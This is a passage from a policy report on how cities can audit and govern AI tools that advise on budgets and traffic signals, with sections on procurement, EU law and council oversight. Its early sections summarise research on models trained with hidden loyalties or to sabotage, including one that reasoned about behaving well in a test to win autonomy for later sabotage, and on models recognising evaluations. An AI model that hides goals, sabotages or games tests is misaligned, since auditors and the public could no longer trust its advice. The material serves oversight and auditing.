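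The model's loyalty to one politician became visible when the researchers told the auditors about both the politician and the trigger, and then swapped in other politicians' names. The trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 18 percent of tests for its own politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. This paired test suggests that a city should repeat the comparison across possible beneficiaries, such as the supplier, its partners and the parties, instead of asking the model whether it has a secret agenda. But a model that behaves differently only under some rare condition could still pass.

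The procedure above includes reading the most extreme answers because an average can hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work openly. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly identified which models were saboteurs in two hours. The agent's own reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because it averaged results over thousands of conversations and so lost clear evidence found in single ones.

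### What a city with only query access can conclude

A clean chat audit should change a city's mind only slightly about hidden objectives. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the model has one, which is probably far too high for a commercial product. If her audit would find it 35.5 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the suspicion to

0.10 × 0.645 / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) = 6.7 percent

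An audit by someone with access to the model's internals and training data would reveal more, so the city should ask the supplier whether one exists, who did it and which version it covered.

Hidden influence on the budget itself is easier to detect. A hidden goal can affect the city's spending only if it changes the AI's answers to budget questions, and the city can test those answers directly. A city auditor can rerun last year's actual requests, whereas Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to search for a rare trigger among all possible conversations.

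### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that all of them internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier could use a model's internal signals to tell the two apart well above chance, though far from perfectly in some cases. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference. But in one of Treutlein and colleagues' conversations, a saboteur refused an improper request after written reasoning about whether the situation was real or a test, and how good behaviour in a test might win it more autonomy for sabotage later.

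A model can recognise a test from the format of its questions. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind their political survey questions, and 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. A city auditor should therefore avoid questionnaires and send requests that look like the budget office's normal work, with real attachments and the usual untidy wording, from an ordinary staff account. She can also compare the test answers with the advice logged during the office's real budget work. If the advice favours one department only in the logs, the model may have recognised the test, or the real requests may have contained something the test left out.

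### What a clean result allows the city to say

Suppose the test with 63 runs in each arm finds a shift of 0.5 points. The auditor could write: "In October we ran one budget task 126 times on the current version of the model. Changing the mayor's party moved the police share by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points either way." The true shift could be as large as 2.6 points, or $260,000 in a $10 million budget. If the city decided beforehand that two points would matter, it hasn't ruled out a shift of that size. About 280 runs in each arm would reduce the margin to one point.

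The result would justify using the model for that task, with normal review, but not announcing that the city's AI is unbiased. A model that recommends 40 percent for the police whichever party the mayor belongs to would pass this test, even if residents want far less. The result also doesn't cover traffic advice, other departments or later versions of the model.

A city can sometimes keep a product that fails a test. If mentioning the mayor's party changes the budget the AI recommends, staff can leave the party out of the prompt and the standing instructions, then run the test again with details that might still hint at the party, such as a campaign slogan.

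## Rules that keep the decision with elected officials

An auditor can test an AI adviser only if the supplier shows her the AI's standing instructions and the city keeps the AI's answers. Unless a rule requires it, suppliers might not share the instructions and busy staff might not save the answers. A city has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Later rules cover the decision itself and what the public can find out afterwards.

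### Before purchase: what European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, puts its heaviest duties on those who supply or use systems it classes as high-risk. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and build in logs and a way for people to oversee it. A city that uses the system must put trained staff in charge of it and keep the logs for at least six months. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce these duties.

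The high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance is exempt, unless an exception for certain failures and malfunctions applies. A supplier therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties just by calling its product an optimiser.

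The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the list to particular products. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. For the systems a mayor is likely to meet, this suggests:

| System | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive signal control | High-risk, if the road authority is a "critical entity" | The software changes the lights itself |
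| Green Light and similar advice | Not high-risk | An engineer makes the change |
| Revenue forecasts, spending searches, rankings and budget drafts | Not high-risk | Budgeting isn't on the list |
| Software that judges who qualifies for a public benefit | High-risk | The list covers access to essential services |

The "critical entity" condition could exclude many cities. The European Commission reads the law as covering a road authority only if its national government has identified it as critical under a separate directive on essential services. The authority doesn't have to tell its suppliers about this status, so residents may not know whether the high-risk duties apply to their traffic lights. The authority can still write those duties into its supplier contracts without giving a reason. Any other city could do the same, which may be simpler than arguing about whether its system is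 legally high-risk.

Even for a critical authority, the classification of adaptive signals isn't settled. The draft guidelines say an assessment should consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. The ordinary controller at a junction enforces minimum crossing times whatever the adaptive software requests, so a supplier could argue that the controller, not the AI, is the safety component. The guidelines also date from May, before the new definition became law. Secure Privacy, a privacy software company, expects the final version by the end of 2026 and notes that it won't be binding, although authorities will use it as their starting point.

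The law's distinction between advice and control also leaves a gap. If an engineer accepts every signal timing the AI proposes without reading it, drivers and pedestrians get the same lights as under an automatic system, but the law's duties for high-risk systems don't apply.

### When the duties start

The duties for systems on this list apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. They normally apply to systems already in service by then only after a significant change in design. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installs adaptive signals in early 2027 could therefore run them for more than three years before the duties apply.

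Some of the duties most useful to residents may never apply to traffic systems. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess how most of the high-risk systems it lists affect people's fundamental rights, but it exempts systems used for road traffic and other critical infrastructure. It also requires these systems to be recorded in national registers instead of the EU's public database.

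Budget advice mostly falls outside the high-risk rules. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq lists the areas these rules cover, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and democratic practices. The democratic practices category concerns how people vote in elections and referendums, not how councillors vote on a budget.

Two lighter duties can still affect a budget office. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This could cover a budget summary on the city's website but not a private memo to the mayor. The city must also help its staff learn about AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that it needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

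### A city's own approval process

American cities can rely even less on general AI law. In Washington State, a bill on high-risk AI failed to advance in the 2025-26 session, according to Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026). Seattle has its own approval process for AI pilots:

1. A department describes the problem, the value it expects and how the tool complies with city policy.
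2. A staff group checks whether AI is the right approach and whether the city already owns something that would do the job.
3. A group with members from the mayor's office, the budget office and key departments decides whether the pilot may go ahead.
4. Specialists review the technical design, security and privacy.
5. After the pilot, the department evaluates it, and the city decides whether to extend the tool to more users.

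This process seems to have some effect, since the city ended four of eight completed pilots, chose to expand three and has yet to decide on one. It is less clear how well the process would catch slanted advice. Seattle's AI plan mentions bias audits, but the main published results are about speed and satisfaction. For example, employees in a 500-user pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat estimated that they saved 2.5 hours a week, which would not reveal a political lean in the tool's advice.

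The people who make these decisions work mainly for the executive, so the council needs a power of its own, and it usually has one over large contracts. In Toronto, a non-competitive purchase needed the council's approval because it exceeded the $500,000 that staff could commit on their own.

A tool's price is a poor guide to its influence on city decisions. Jacksonville paid only $9,500 for its budget pilot because the suppliers covered the rest, and San José's 89 ChatGPT licences cost about $35,000. Seattle's existing Microsoft licence includes Copilot Chat at no extra cost. A council that reviews only expensive contracts would miss all three. It could instead require a review of any tool that ranks spending, forecasts revenue or changes signal timings, and count subsidised pilots at their full price. Seattle IT expects vendors to charge little at first and much more in later years.

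### In the contract: Toronto's single supplier

Toronto took more care than most cities before buying adaptive signals, yet it ended up with only one supplier. The city planned to hold a competition if at least two systems passed its pilot. When only one, SCATS, passed, staff asked the council to approve a contract of up to $23.8 million over five years without a new competition. The supplier, TransCore, was the only authorised sub-distributor of SCATS in North America. Transport for NSW, an Australian state agency, kept the intellectual property in the software, and Toronto needed a separate licence from the agency.

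The pilot gave the city good evidence about performance but weakened its position in negotiating the price. If TransCore had raised its price, Toronto could not have bought the same system from another North American distributor. The limit on the contract's total cost gave some protection for five years, but the signals will probably last longer.

Suppose moving a city's traffic signals to another supplier's system would cost $20 million, and the new equipment would last ten years. The current supplier could then charge almost $2 million a year more than its rival before switching would save the city money.

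Toronto's slow expansion of SCATS has limited its dependence on the system. The 2020 plan called for 500 SCATS signals by 2025, but the city had installed only about 185, or roughly 8 percent of its 2,400 signals. The other signals still run on fixed plans, so the city's engineers know how to write them. A city that switched every signal to SCATS and let those engineers go would be much more dependent on it.

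### Clauses that matter

The U.S. Conference of Mayors' playbook advises cities to insist on full access to their raw data and to prevent vendors from reselling it. It also suggests asking whether the contract lets the city export its data in a standard format at no cost. This is sound advice, but owning the data doesn't tell a mayor why the software recommended roads over youth centres. For that, the contract needs further clauses:

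| Subject | What the supplier agrees to | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Disclose the objective, constraints, weights and standing instructions, and let the city publish them | A default weight makes a political choice |
| Settings | List every function that shares data or leaves out options, and switch it off unless the city asks for it | Officials run a function they don't know about, as with Denver's cameras |
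| Logs | Keep each question, answer and model version, and hand them over on request | Nobody can show what the advice was |
| Changes | Give 30 days' notice of a new model or default, and access to it for testing | Last year's test result no longer applies |
| Data | Leave ownership with the city and export everything free in a standard format | The city pays to get its own records back |
| A way back | Help with a handover, and leave the old timing plans or spreadsheets usable | The city can't afford to leave |

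The city has to enforce these clauses itself, so someone must read the logs and notices. It should also write a penalty into the contract, such as a reduced fee, because ending the contract over one missed notice is often too drastic.

Suppliers will resist some of the terms. A traffic company may call its weights a trade secret. An LLM has no list of the weights it gives to schools and police, so the disclosure clause can cover only its standing instructions and any scoring formula around the model. A supplier may also refuse to keep an old version running for one customer, in which case the city needs enough notice to repeat its tests before the new version takes over.

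A small city acting alone has little power to bargain over these terms. The Government AI Coalition, which San José founded, now has about 900 member organisations and develops shared standards for vendors. Seattle requires an "AI Vendor FactSheet" as part of its purchasing review. A standard form saves a town from writing its own, and a supplier is less likely to give up hundreds of customers than one. Waiting can also help. Seattle put off major AI investments in 2024, and its technology department says that vendors had trouble meeting the city's privacy requirements at the time and that prices have since fallen dramatically.

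### Denver's refusal to renew

Councils can also end a contract that the mayor wants to keep. In autumn 2026, Denver's council voted 9-3 against a five-year, $3.9 million extension of Citibot's contract, Denver7 reported. Citibot's chatbot, "Sunny", answers residents' questions and takes reports of potholes. Councilman Paul Kashmann saw no benefit in replacing people who need to earn a living, and wanted the city to decide where AI needs boundaries. Mayor Mike Johnston's office replied that Sunny had a satisfaction rating of around 90 percent, could process 72 languages and had shortened waits on the city's 311 information line.

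Sunny serves residents and doesn't advise the mayor, but a council could stop a budget tool with the same kind of vote. The report includes only Kashmann's reasons, so it is unclear whether the majority objected to AI, the price or the length of the contract. Samuel Jay, a professor at Metropolitan State University of Denver, suggested that money may have been a factor because cities can now build such chatbots fairly easily.

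The timing also made it harder for the council to refuse the contract. The existing contract ran only to the end of October, and the city expected 311 calls to rise by 40 percent if Sunny became unavailable. The city planned to hire and train three more agents by the following summer, but some might not be ready by November. The 40 percent estimate came from the side that wanted the contract, so the council had reason to question it, but it had little time to get another one. The mayor's office said it would meet the council to get the contract back on track.

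A contract for an AI product could require city staff to propose any renewal six months before the contract expires and to include a costed plan for running the service without the product. The council could then refuse to renew without interrupting the service, and the supplier would know that the council had this option.

### At the decision: a one-page statement

Four rules could keep a mayor's choice visible after the software produces its advice. A person must sign the goals and their weights before seeing any result. The proposal must include at least two options, a statement to the council of where staff used AI, and the name of someone accountable for the proposal.

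The page lets a councillor who disagrees with the proposal see which number to dispute. For the $10 million budget in the worked example, it might read: "The mayor set economic benefit at 60 percent and social need at 40 percent on 3 March. Software ranked the bids and put roads, bus lanes and drains first. If the weight on economic benefit fell below 46 percent, youth centres would replace roads. The budget director checked the costs and is responsible for this proposal."

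The council can enforce such a rule by refusing to hold a hearing on a proposal that arrives without the page. It may need to write this into its rules of procedure, since a mayor could otherwise treat it as a request. No city seems to have published a test of all four rules together. San Francisco's experience with school schedules gives some support for presenting several options, and research on accountability supports naming a person, but neither shows that a form would improve a city budget.

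The staff time required depends on how widely the city applies the rules. If the page takes an hour to write, covering 40 large budget proposals would take about one working week. Covering 2,000 small signal changes would occupy an employee for a year, and councillors wouldn't read the results. Signals therefore need a different rule. The council could approve the objectives and limits once a year, for example that no retiming may lengthen a bus route by more than 30 seconds in total. Engineers would work freely within those limits and bring only the exceptions back to the council.

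A stricter rule could also discourage disclosure, because an aide may not mention the chatbot if using AI means extra steps. This is a good reason to require the goals, the options and the named person for every large proposal, whether or not AI helped draft it, and to keep the AI disclosure to a single line.

### When a signature becomes a formality

The most serious objection to these rules is that people may approve the AI's advice without checking it. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people often can't provide that oversight, and that the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He argued that they can also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed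 oversight works, with democratic review before adoption.

In MissionSquare's survey, 28 percent of government workers said hardly anyone or nobody reviewed AI results, which fits Green's warning. But Boston's engineers reversed about a third of Green Light's changes, and engineers in Greater Manchester ignored many recommendations. Human approval can work when reviewers know the subject, can measure the result and are free to refuse. A councillor who gets a 400-page budget two weeks before the vote has few of these advantages.

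A city can check whether its managers review AI recommendations carefully. The simplest measure is the time they spend. A manager who approves 200 recommendations in an hour has spent an average of 18 seconds on each. The city can also track how often managers reject recommendations, although a low rate could mean that the advice is good.

A better test is to plant errors. An auditor could add 20 flawed recommendations to a year's budget work, such as a cost that doesn't match the ledger, and remove any the reviewer misses before they reach the council. If she catches six, her rate for such errors is about 30 percent, though with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. Even at 54 percent, her approval would give limited protection. She should know that such tests happen, but not which items are false. The city shouldn't try this with live traffic signals, where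 a missed error could hurt someone.

The named person must also have the power to reject the advice. If a director buys a tool and tells a junior analyst to use it, the director should sign for it, because the analyst would take the blame without being able to change anything.

### Whether residents accept AI-assisted budgets

People's views of AI in government depend partly on whether politicians keep the decision. In an experiment Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published in 2020, 572 people judged three ways of deciding the European Union's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together.

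Participants tended to see the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. They judged politicians advised by AI about as favourably as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided without AI.

This supports leaving the final decision to elected officials, but it is modest evidence for a city. The participants read about distant EU institutions, not a mayor who might close their library. Opinions may also have changed since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The experiment measured how legitimate a decision seemed from a description. Checks on what officials do are still needed, because a city could earn the same approval by saying that politicians decide, even if they only sign what the software recommends.

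### Afterwards: registers and their gaps

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with each system's purpose and owner. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first city registers in September 2020, each with only a few entries. Amsterdam's included software that sorts residents' complaints about public spaces. Lebanon, New Hampshire, posts a list of every AI tool it uses, and San José reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents, according to WSFL.

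A register helps people who don't yet know what to ask. For example, a reporter who sees that the budget office uses a scoring tool can request its weights. But a register depends on departments reporting their own systems, and even requiring them to do so may not be enough. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is mandatory for central government departments but only recommended for local councils. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the government announced the requirement that February. A batch of new records followed in December.

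Little public evidence shows how many residents read these registers or whether an entry has ever changed a decision. It is easier to study whether a register is complete, because an auditor can compare it with the city's software purchases and ask each department what it uses, as Fort Worth's auditors did when they found AI in 18 of 27 departments.

Even a complete register of a city's AI tools doesn't show what staff use general chatbots for. One entry describes a signal system fairly well because the system has one purpose, but an entry such as "Copilot Chat, used by all departments" could cover everything from correcting spelling to ranking budget cuts. The register would be more useful if it added a separate entry whenever staff regularly use a chatbot for budget options, forecasts or advice to the council.

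### Seattle's reports to its council

During its budget process in autumn 2025, Seattle's council requested quarterly reports on the city's AI tools and their costs, its partnerships, and the lessons from its pilots. The first report, which arrived in April 2026, records 22 approved AI products in active use and names 17 departments that have been through the review process.

The report also shows why councillors have to read such documents closely. Its summary lists 16 pilots, one of them paused. A table on the next page lists five as paused or cancelled, and its categories add up to 20. The difference may only be due to definitions, but a councillor can't tell which number to use. The report leaves the cost of individual tools to the next edition, although the council had asked for the costs of each initiative.

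The reports come every quarter, so the council can ask again, and it can withhold money if the answers don't improve. This gives the council more leverage than it would get from a website that nobody has to present in person. The request came through the budget process, so another council could copy it without waiting for a new state or national law.

### Chatbot conversations as public records

Checking what a chatbot advised the mayor's office requires the conversation itself, because a register shows only that the office uses the chatbot. In many places, existing law probably already treats these conversations as public records. Washington State's Public Records Act, for example, defines a public record as any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps, whatever its physical form. An employee's questions to a chatbot about next year's library budget,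 and the chatbot's answers, almost certainly fit that definition.

Residents and reporters enforce this right by asking for the records and, if the city refuses, going to court. But the records may arrive too late to influence the vote. Washington's law lets agencies withhold preliminary drafts and recommendations while officials are still deliberating, so the conversation could stay private until the council has adopted the budget. Voters can still use the records to hold the mayor to account, and the one-page statement helps the council before it votes.

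The right is also useless if nobody kept the conversation. Some chatbots let users delete their history, and an aide may use a personal account that the city can't search. A city should provide an approved account, set it to save conversations automatically, and keep those about the budget for as long as it keeps other budget papers. Staff will sometimes enter personal details about residents, which the city must take time to remove before release.

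Some employees may ask fewer frank questions if they know that others could read them. The same is true of email, and the exemption for drafts gives employees some protection. A mayor can still use a chatbot to test an unpopular idea, such as closing a fire station, but she should expect to explain later why she asked.
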